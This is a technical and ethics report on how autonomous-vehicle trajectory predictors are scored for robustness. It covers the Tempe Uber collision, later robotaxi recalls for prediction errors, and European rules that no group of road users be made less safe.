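# Ethical goals for the robustness of autonomous vehicle prediction systems and how they are turned into measurable targets

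## What driving prediction does, and what robustness means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver while it is switched on. To choose a safe path, it needs to estimate where other road users will be a few seconds later. A trajectory prediction model computes their likely positions from the layout of the road and the past movement of pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Prediction errors can lead to injuries to people who never agreed to the risk. Lawmakers, engineers and ethicists have therefore proposed goals for prediction systems, such as protecting pedestrians, and have tried to express them as numbers that can be checked in tests.

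Injuries are a poor test of a predictor because serious collisions are rare per kilometre driven and happen only after the design decisions that led to them. Engineers therefore rely mostly on proxy measures, which are quantities they can measure now that stand in for the harm they want to prevent. Many of these concern robustness, which is how well a predictor keeps its performance when something disturbs its input or the situation differs from its training data.

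### From the sensors to the brakes

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated car as a set of operational layers. Localisation finds the car's position on a detailed digital map. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) signals into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. Tracking links each object's successive positions into a history, and prediction extends that history into the future. Planning then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and control converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Some systems use a grid laid over the road instead of a list of objects. They estimate the probability that each cell is occupied, now and at later moments, and the planner steers around the cells likely to be occupied.

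Errors at one stage of this chain affect the next. If perception loses a cyclist behind a van for half a second, prediction starts from an incomplete history and planning starts from a poor forecast. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) warns that such errors accumulate, and that a system which ignores them makes overconfident decisions. It also criticises the public benchmarks used to compare predictors, which usually supply clean histories and only check the forecast against a recording. No planner acts on the forecast, and no pedestrian reacts to what the car does next, so a better benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean the car will drive better.

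A prediction error about a pedestrian is more dangerous than the same error about a car, partly because a car's occupants are protected by a steel shell, belts and airbags. A pedestrian is a vulnerable road user, meaning someone on the road without a protective shell. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) cites the World Health Organization's 2018 estimate that pedestrians account for 23 per cent of the world's 1.35 million annual road deaths, or roughly 310,000 people. A forecast that is wrong by 2 m along the lane may still place a car in its lane and several metres ahead, but for someone at the roadside, 2 m can be the distance between the pavement and the path of the traffic. Pedestrians can also start, stop or turn within a single step, which gives the predictor very little movement to work from.

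### The task, stated formally

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, set the problem out in a few symbols. A scene holds $N$ road users, whom the field calls agents. The state of agent $i$ at time $t$ contains its position and sometimes its speed, acceleration and heading. The observed states over the last $H$ time steps form the input $X$, the states over the next $T$ steps form the future $Y$, and a model $M$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ has to approximate the one from the other:

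$$X=(X^{-H+1},\dots,X^0),\qquad Y=(Y^1,\dots,Y^T),\qquad \hat Y=M_\theta(X)\approx Y$$

$T$ is the prediction horizon. On ETH/UCY, a widely used collection of filmed pedestrians, researchers usually take $H=8$ and $T=12$ at 0.4 seconds a step, so the model predicts the next 4.8 seconds of walking from the previous 3.2. On Argoverse 2, a benchmark recorded by cars in six US cities, the model predicts the next 6 seconds from the previous 5. Developers fit $\theta$ on one part of the recordings and measure the error on the rest.

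One forecast per person is seldom enough, because the same history can lead to different futures. Someone standing at a crossing may wait or walk. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Kothari and Alahi, 2022) points out that a network trained to minimise squared distance to the recorded outcomes will predict their average. Suppose that half of the people at a crossing stay at the kerb and the other half are 4.2 m into the road after three seconds. The average forecast puts each of them 2.1 m into the road, where none of them will be. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) notes that scoring only the most probable path tends to favour models with a single averaged output, although their trajectories are unrealistic. Most current predictors output $K$ candidate paths per agent, often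 with a probability for each.

### Scoring a forecast

The basic measure is displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual position. Averaged over the whole forecast it gives the average displacement error (ADE), and at the last step alone the final displacement error (FDE):

$$\mathrm{ADE}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_i^{\,t}-y_i^{\,t}\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_i=\lVert \hat y_i^{\,T}-y_i^{\,T}\rVert$$

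Benchmarks then average over all agents. The formulas in *Recover to Predict* (2026) give every agent the same weight, $1/N$, whether it is a lorry or a child.

The miss rate counts each forecast as a hit or a miss instead of measuring how far off it is. On Argoverse 2, according to *LANet* (2025), a forecast misses when no predicted path ends within 2.0 m of the person's true end point. The nuScenes benchmark uses the same name and the same 2 m threshold, but its test is stricter. *GC-GAT* (2025) explains that a path misses on nuScenes if it is more than 2 m from the true path at any moment, even if it later comes back within that distance.

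Collision rate and off-road rate measure how plausible predictions are. Hagenus and colleagues define the collision rate as the percentage of samples in which an agent's predicted path runs into a neighbour's. These are collisions between forecasts, not actual crashes, and a high rate shows that the model has not learned how people make room for each other. The off-road rate measures how often predicted paths leave the road or, in the nuScenes version, how much of a path lies outside the drivable area. It is a sensible check on forecasts for cars but means little for pedestrians, because the pavement counts as off-road.

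A predictor that outputs $K$ candidate paths is usually graded by best-of-K scoring, which computes the error of every path and keeps only the smallest. The reason is that a predictor that offers both "waits" and "walks" for a person should not be penalised for the future that did not occur. *GContextFormer* (2025) also defends the method on the practical grounds that downstream software can pick the most suitable candidate. But the planner has to act before the person moves, and only a recording made afterwards shows which candidate was most suitable.

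The stronger complaint is that best-of-K scoring doesn't penalize the discarded paths, however bad they are. *Scene Compliant Trajectory Forecast with Agent-Centric Spatio-Temporal Grids* (2019) noted that the score measures recall (whether the true future is somewhere in the set) but not precision (how much of the set is reasonable). *PRANK* (2020) noted that the score also ignores the stated probabilities, so a developer can improve it by having the model output a spread of paths to which it assigns little probability.

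Kothari and Alahi tested the complaint with a deliberately crude predictor. It uses a pedestrian's last velocity to draw a fan of 20 paths, combining five directions (straight on, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds. It has no learned parameters and ignores other people. On best-of-20 error, the fan equalled or beat their own trained network in all five ETH/UCY scenes. Its collision rate was roughly two to four times as high, for example 5.1 against 1.2 per cent in the scene called Hotel. The collision comparison favours the network they were proposing, and learned models do not always do better on this measure. The fan had fewer predicted collisions than Social-STGCNN, a published learned model, in every scene. Neither caveat changes the finding that a simple rule can match trained networks on best-of-20 error.

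Uhlemann and colleagues compared five well-known pedestrian models on ETH/UCY with a baseline that assumes everyone keeps moving at their last observed velocity. With 20 predicted paths each, the networks easily beat the baseline. The best, AgentFormer, had a mean final error of 0.39 m, against 1.14 m for the baseline. When each model was limited to one path, which the researchers say is what planners usually use, none of the five beat the baseline, and AgentFormer fell to second last. The scenes contain only pedestrians, so the ranking may not hold in mixed traffic.

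Researchers have tried several ways to improve best-of-$K$ scoring. Kothari and Alahi lower $K$ from 20 to 3. Argoverse 2 adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to its best path. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) distinguishes collision rates computed over all $K$ samples from an "optimistic" version computed only on the best one. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) favours joint scoring, which grades a whole scene at once, so a researcher cannot combine the pedestrian's best path from one candidate future with the car's best path from another. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call best-of-$K$ potentially misleading and want a measure that can show that a model does not produce bad trajectories, but they consider finding a complete one an open problem.

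### Three meanings of robustness

All these scores measure performance on ordinary test data. Robustness concerns how the scores change when the data change, and researchers use the word in three different senses.

Robustness to worst-case perturbations concerns small changes to the input that someone has searched for because they do the most damage. A tester looks for the disturbance $\delta$, within a limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the error largest:

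$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{error}\big(M_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)$$

The result means little unless the tester states the attack model, which specifies what changes the adversary may make and how large they may be. Any change to a history of positions should be one that a real vehicle or person could carry out. Fernández Llorca and colleagues show a case in which shifting the observed positions by less than 5 cm produced a forecast collision.

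Natural noise occurs without an adversary. Sensor readings scatter, a tracker loses a person for a few frames, or somebody emerges from behind a parked van and the system has only one observation of them. To test for this, the tester draws disturbances of the kind and size that occur in normal driving and measures typical performance. Models differ considerably in how much a short history affects them. When Uhlemann and colleagues cut the history to one observation, average displacement error rose as high as 3.76 m for Y-Net, the worst-affected model, and 1.94 m for AgentFormer. For Trajectron++ and SGAN, a second observation changed the error by less than a centimetre.

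Under distribution shift, the scene differs from those in the training data, though the input may be accurate. The scene might be in a different country, at an unfamiliar junction, or include a kind of road user that rarely appears in the recordings. The standard split into training and test data hides this problem because both parts usually come from the same recordings. Testers have to hold back whole types of scene to expose it. Hagenus and colleagues note that recordings from the United States, western Europe and east Asia dominate the available datasets, and that safety-critical events are scarce in all of them.

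A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others. Hagenus and colleagues report that training a model on perturbed data often lowers its accuracy on clean data. Resistance to noise does not help a model predict how a wheelchair user will move if its training data included no wheelchair users. Stability alone can also be a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that forecasts "everyone stays where they are" whatever the input would be perfectly stable under any perturbation.

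### Ten people at a kerb

Suppose ten pedestrians stand at a kerb and the model predicts that all of them will wait. Nine do, but the tenth steps out at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace. After three seconds, that pedestrian is $1.4\times 3=4.2$ m from the predicted position, in the path of the traffic. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 m in that time.

The other nine errors are zero, so the mean final error is $4.2/10=0.42$ m, which would look like a good forecast in a results table. The miss rate with a 2 m threshold is 10 per cent, which at least reflects the one large error. The collision rate is zero because all ten forecasts are stationary and cannot collide with each other.

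Other forecasts for the same ten people show how much a forecast's rating depends on the choice of score. The last column gives the average error over the worst tenth of cases, a simple form of conditional value at risk, the tail measure that *GContextFormer* reports alongside the usual measures.

| Forecast | Mean final error | Miss rate at 2 m | Mean error, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path each: all ten wait | 0.42 m | 10% | 4.2 m |
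| One path each: the step is forecast, but every end point is 0.5 m off | 0.50 m | 0% | 0.5 m |
| Two paths each, "waits" and "steps out"; only the better one counts | 0 m | 0% | 0 m |

The first forecast has a lower mean error than the second, although only the second would have given the planner reason to brake. The third has a perfect score in every column, but it is identical for all ten people and so doesn't show which of them will walk. Adding the Argoverse 2 penalty for low probability hardly helps. If the model gives "steps out" a probability of 10 per cent for each person, which matches what happened, the average penalty is 0.090. If it gives only 1 per cent, the penalty is 0.098, so understating the danger tenfold raises the penalty by less than 0.01.

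The miss rate also leaves out dangerous errors that fall below its threshold. If the tenth person had walked at 0.6 m/s, the final error would have been 1.8 m and the miss rate zero, even though the person would have been nearly 2 m into the road. Displacement error also doesn't depend on which way the model is wrong. Predicting that the person steps out when they wait gives the same 4.2 m error as predicting that they wait when they step out, although the first mistake leads to needless braking and the second to a collision.

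The example is fairly realistic. The constant-velocity baseline would predict "all ten wait" for people standing still, and it beat five neural networks when each had one guess. Uhlemann and colleagues also examined a scene in which a pedestrian changed from one state of motion to another, and every model they tested failed to anticipate the change. This single case gives no failure rate, but the tenth person's safety depends on predicting this kind of change. Choosing a metric means deciding whose errors count most, and a mean over all agents gives most of the weight to the nine who waited.

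### From an ethical aim to a number

Four aims recur in discussions of automated driving:

- Less harm overall: automated vehicles should cause fewer deaths and injuries than conventional driving does.
- No group worse off: a fall in the total does not excuse a rise in risk for, say, cyclists, a rule that a report for the European Commission set out.
- Special care for the vulnerable: people without a protective shell should get more caution than their numbers alone would earn them.
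- Fair sharing of risk: a car should not make its passengers safer by moving the danger onto people outside it.

These ethical goals require different measurements. The average error across everyone gives only a rough indication of whether overall harm has fallen. Checking whether a group has become worse off requires computing the error separately for that group, and special care for the vulnerable requires giving their errors more weight or setting a stricter limit on them. No displacement error metric can measure how risk is shared, because that also depends on how the planner uses the forecast.

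Turning any of these aims into a test takes four steps, whether a legislature, a standards body or a laboratory does it. The steps are to state the ethical aim, choose a measurable quantity to represent it, set a threshold for acceptable results, and identify which authority set the threshold and who can be held accountable if it is wrong.

The miss rate on Argoverse 2, a research benchmark, shows how incomplete a measurable target can be. The benchmark defines it as the share of agents whose end point the model misses by more than 2 m, but the aim behind it is harder to identify. The 2 m limit is reasonable for cars, since that is about the distance from the middle of one lane into the next, but a pedestrian 2 m into the road is already in traffic. The leaderboard also ranks models by miss rate without setting a rate above which a predictor is unfit for the road.

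## The 2018 Tempe collision and later recalls for prediction errors

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

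The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away. At 44 mph (71 km/h), it could have stopped in a little over 40 m, even under the braking limits Uber had set. The failure came between detection and braking. Starting 5.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted for about four seconds that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane.

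### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software first merged the lidar, radar and camera data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then assigned the object a goal typical of its class and position. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. Finally, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate several possible paths. Objects classified as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

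The NTSB reconstructed what this process produced for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
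| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the pause began.

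When the one-second suppression of braking ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that even its maximum permitted braking would not prevent a collision. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down from about six seconds to about one second before impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car had slowed mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

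The one-second pause probably mattered less than the forecasts before it. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking build up slowly. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph. With a correct forecast two or three seconds earlier, the car could have stopped.

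### A person with no place in the specification

Two design choices produced these forecasts. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and started again from the latest position. Each change cut the observed history to a single step ($H=1$), which is too little to estimate direction or speed. The class changed so often that the software repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object. If it had kept her earlier positions, even a constant-velocity forecast would probably have placed her in the car's lane.

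The other choice was that pedestrians near a crosswalk could be assigned the goal of crossing, while pedestrians elsewhere got no explicit goal. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It also states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. According to the final report, however, the software could use a person's observed speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

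The two choices made each other worse. Several times from 3.9 seconds before impact, the pedestrian's assigned class stayed the same long enough for some history to accumulate. Each time until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software then predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned her the goal that a vehicle or bicycle in that position would normally have. Keeping the history would have helped, but the software also needed to allow for someone walking across the lanes.

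Uber's software could leave people who cross mid-block less protected without anyone at the company deciding that they deserved less protection. Listing only the usual goals of usual road users was enough. The list described how people ought to use the road, but the software used it to predict how they would. Most people use the road as they should most of the time, so the difference is easy to miss. Tests written from the same specification would not reveal it either, because they would include no mid-block crossings.

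A prediction system has to estimate where a person will be, even if that person should have waited. Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law, signs on the central reservation told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the NTSB thought that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. But the site also gave reason to expect people on foot. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away, and a brick pattern on the reservation looked like a path leading to the road. Three months after the collision, the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in 24 hours, though a nearby concert probably inflated the figure. Later laws and standards have tried to settle how far a system may rely on others to obey the rules.

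Uber chose the three braking values that determined the car's response: 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ and one second. These values helped keep the ride smooth and avoid false alarms. There was no comparable number, for the aim of protecting a person in the road, for how reliably the software should recognise someone crossing between junctions and predict their movements.

### Changes at Uber and the Board's recommendations

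The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed four contributing causes: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Its findings also described the prediction failure as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had not managed.

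Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed action suppression, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which had switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, now stayed on. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

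At the investigators' request, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 m, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay makes the diagnosis credible. It is weaker evidence that the fix would work in other situations, because Uber ran it on the scene that had prompted the changes, and the replay could not separate their effects from those of other improvements in the new version. Uber also said that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, far below the car's speed in Tempe.

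The Board made six recommendations. In two, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require companies that test automated cars to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate them. In two more, it asked Arizona to require developers to apply with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building its safety management system.

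None of the National Transportation Safety Board's six recommendations sets a target for prediction or lists the road users a system must be able to handle. The Board reasoned that a developmental system will fail in some situations, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. That is sensible advice for test cars with operators, but it is much less useful for driverless cars, which have nobody on board to catch a wrong prediction.

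### Recalls that name a wrong prediction

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA under a regulation known as Part 573. For a company that owns its whole robotaxi fleet, a "recall" is usually a software update, often one that it installed before filing. The company writes the description of the defect itself, so these filings give a detailed account of what went wrong in one scene and usually only a brief explanation of why.

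Cruise, then the robotaxi unit of General Motors, described a collision with an articulated bus in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco, and the software initially perceived both of its sections, but then the rear section hid the front one. Although the bus was braking, the software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. In *Why we do AV recalls*, Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and put the impact speed at about 10 mph. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car.

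Cruise's software relied on an estimate of something it could no longer detect, which is nearly the reverse of the error in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a tracking history it needed. A predictor also has to become less certain as its information ages, so "keep the tracking history" would be a poor general rule to draw from Tempe.

In Waymo's case, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The software mispredicted the pickup's motion, and a Waymo car hit it from behind. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Because every car in the fleet ran the same software, any car that met this situation was likely to make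 the same mistake, though the situation may well be exceptionally rare, as Waymo said.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed a recall on 1 May 2025 after one of its robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The car had edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and stopped. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right to avoid the car, and the two collided. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane.

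The word "confident" in that filing matters because it makes the error one of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A car pulling out of a driveway may go or wait, and a forecast that gives both outcomes sensible probabilities lets the planner prepare for either. Best-of-$K$ scoring ignores those probabilities, so it could miss such an error.

An earlier Zoox recall, from March 2025, involved the opposite mistake, hard braking for dangers that did not exist. This happened once for a cyclist riding alongside and once when the software wrongly anticipated a collision. In both cases a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, according to the company's chronology published by NHTSA. NHTSA's investigation, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), attributed four collisions partly to such braking, each involving a vulnerable road user.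 Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, even though its remedy was dangerous. Making a predictor more cautious towards people ahead may transfer some of the risk to a motorcyclist behind.

The second Zoox recall of May 2025 concerned a fault in detection, and its filing does not name a prediction error, although it is often grouped with the Las Vegas recall. An e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then began to move, without touching the rider. Zoox stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that, at very low speed or when pulling away, its software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. The recall still belongs in the comparison because a predictor cannot forecast the motion of a person who has dropped out of its input.

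| Recall filed | Error | Harm | Vehicles | Collision to software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | Hidden front of a bus predicted to keep moving | One collision, no injuries | 300 | 2 days |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Wrong path for a pickup towed at an angle | Two collisions, no injuries | 444 | 9 to 32 days |
| Zoox, March 2025 | Collision predicted where none was coming | Four collisions, three with injuries | 258 | About 3 months for test cars, 6 for robotaxis |
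| Zoox, 1 May 2025 | Creeping car predicted to pull out | One collision, no injuries | 270 | 9 days |
| Zoox, 22 May 2025 | Person on the ground no longer detected | One collision, minor injuries | 270 | 13 days |

The nearest case from 2026 is the August recall by Avride, another robotaxi developer. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), after Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid obstacles. The recall summary, *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026), covers 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride described the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Either a wrong forecast of the neighbouring vehicle's movement or a planning fault could produce such a manoeuvre, and Avride's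 description doesn't show which occurred.

Other filings from 2026 describe different failures. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, and Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might fail to detect heavy smoke. One Waymo recall from November, however, resembles the Tempe and Cruise bus collisions. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a police officer waved a robotaxi to a stop, passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off into a collision because the software had again mishandled information about someone it could no longer see.

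### Mechanisms, rates and repairs

A good case report can show how a failure happens. The Tempe collision revealed that software could lose a person's direction of travel when it changed how it classified them, which an average error over a test set would not have shown. One case is enough to prove that such a failure is possible, and engineers at other companies can check whether their own software has the same weakness.

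Individual cases cannot show how often prediction errors occur, because the filings do not report how many times the software encountered comparable scenes. The Cruise recall covered the 300 vehicles running the faulty software, which had been on the road for ten weeks. It is unknown how many articulated buses those vehicles followed in that time, or how many wrong forecasts passed without contact. Fleet-wide injury rates do not isolate prediction errors, since they combine all causes of harm.

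A clean record is also weak evidence about a rare failure. Before the Tempe collision, Uber's automated test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, according to the NTSB. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and an Uber car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. If a system fails independently with probability $p$ each time it encounters a certain scene, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5 per cent at about $n=3/p$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure. The encounters may not be independent, as the two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup suggest.

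The repairs in the table were quick, which is an advantage of software, and some seem to have worked. Zoox told NHTSA that it had seen no further cases of the two needless-braking faults after April 2024. But a developer who fixes a fault in one scene and tests the fix only on that scene learns little about how the software handles similar scenes. Two other Waymo recalls, neither for a prediction error, suggest how this can go wrong.

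In December 2025 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. By then it had updated every affected car. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the known incidents had occurred after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

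Waymo's recalls over closed motorway lanes followed a similar pattern. In June 2026 Waymo began updating its software to recognise and avoid closed construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). AutoSpies counted eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, after which Waymo suspended motorway trips and filed another recall.

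A robustness target based on the Tempe collision would have to cover more than the single scene tested in Uber's replay. It would have to include people on foot, pushing a bicycle or a pram, or using a wheelchair, who cross at any point and at various speeds while the software changes how it classifies them. The target would also need a measure, such as the share of those scenes in which the software predicts a path into the car's lane early enough for ordinary braking, as well as a minimum for that share and a body with the authority to set it.

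## The European rule that no group of road users may be made less safe

The US investigators of the Tempe collision set no minimum for prediction and did not list the road users it should cover. The European Commission had asked fourteen specialists in ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving what automated vehicles must do to be ethically acceptable. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) contains their twenty recommendations. The first includes a rule that no category of road user may face a higher risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, even if total injuries fall.

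The recommendations are advice, not law, and the Commission noted that they did not necessarily reflect its own views.

### What the expert group asked for

Recommendation 1 first requires manufacturers to ensure that automated vehicles do not increase the total physical harm to their users and other road users, compared with "an appropriately calculated benchmark based on conventional driving". The experts derived this requirement from non-maleficence, the duty not to injure, and the group rule from the principle of justice. Their examples of groups are pedestrians, cyclists, motorbike users and vehicle passengers. They also ruled out offsetting extra injuries with other benefits, such as cleaner air or shorter traffic jams.

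The rule applies to each new model and each software update, so a developer cannot offset a version that is worse for cyclists against an earlier version that was better, or against another company's cars. An industry average can hide large differences between companies, as early figures from San Francisco show. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot, and about 59 and 64 for the two driverless services that Cruise ran in the same city. Those rates are based on only about 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, but a fourfold gap is hard to attribute to chance.

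In Recommendation 5, the experts proposed using automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities on the road as well as to prevent new harm. Researchers would calculate the ratio of each group's share of the harm to its share of road use, measured for instance in person-hours. If cyclists' share of deaths were far higher than their share of road use, and cars were involved in many of those deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their vehicles would lower the ratio. A car might slow down near cyclists or leave them more room.

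The experts accepted such measures only if the car can detect the group and respond to it reliably, and if the extra protection does not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. They said the protection would correct an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, rather than place a higher value on a cyclist's safety.

The group rule's threshold is the human injury rate, but the experts did not put a number on it. They asked manufacturers to state which benchmarks they were using for now and left policymakers to define a standard set later.

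### From "no worse" to "equally safe"

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, took up these aims in its work on trustworthy vehicles. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) expected policymakers to require the same level of safety for all road users. They repeated the aim in the Centre's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and added that automated vehicles can endanger unidentified people who have not consented to the risk.

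Equal safety is a stricter aim than the expert group's rule. If cyclists suffer four injuries per million hours on the road and car occupants suffer one, a fleet that halves both rates makes neither group less safe, but cyclists still face four times the risk.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez illustrated their aim with a child and an adult at the kerb. A good predictor estimates that the child is more likely to step out, so the car slows for the child and keeps its speed for the adult. The car treats them differently so that they are equally safe.

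They called their position only "partially in line" with the experts' Recommendation 5. They worried that tying a car's caution to a group's vulnerability, measured by its death rate or by disability, might itself be discrimination, because people could see it as valuing some lives more than others. They preferred to base differences in treatment on differences in behaviour.

The disagreement matters for a cyclist who rides in a steady line. An autonomous car may be able to predict the cyclist's path as confidently as another car's, so the cyclist's behaviour gives no reason to leave extra room. But a collision at the same speed will injure the cyclist more than a driver. Treating road users according to their behaviour alone would therefore leave the cyclist less safe, which conflicts with the aim of equal safety. The expert group's approach fits that aim better because it starts from the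 injuries.

In 2024, a team led by the Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, returned to the simpler rule. In the same chapter, they suggested scoring predictors separately for different kinds of interaction, such as following someone or avoiding a collision, but they did not suggest separate scores for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups.

### The rule as an inequality

Let $I_g$ be the number of injuries in group $g$ and $E_g$ the exposure over which they occurred. With $A$ for automated vehicles and $H$ for human drivers, the rule is:

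$$\frac{I_g^{A}}{E_g^{A}}\;\le\;\frac{I_g^{H}}{E_g^{H}}\qquad\text{for every group } g$$

Anyone who applies the rule has to choose the groups, the unit of exposure, the human baseline and the severity of injury, and each choice can change the result.

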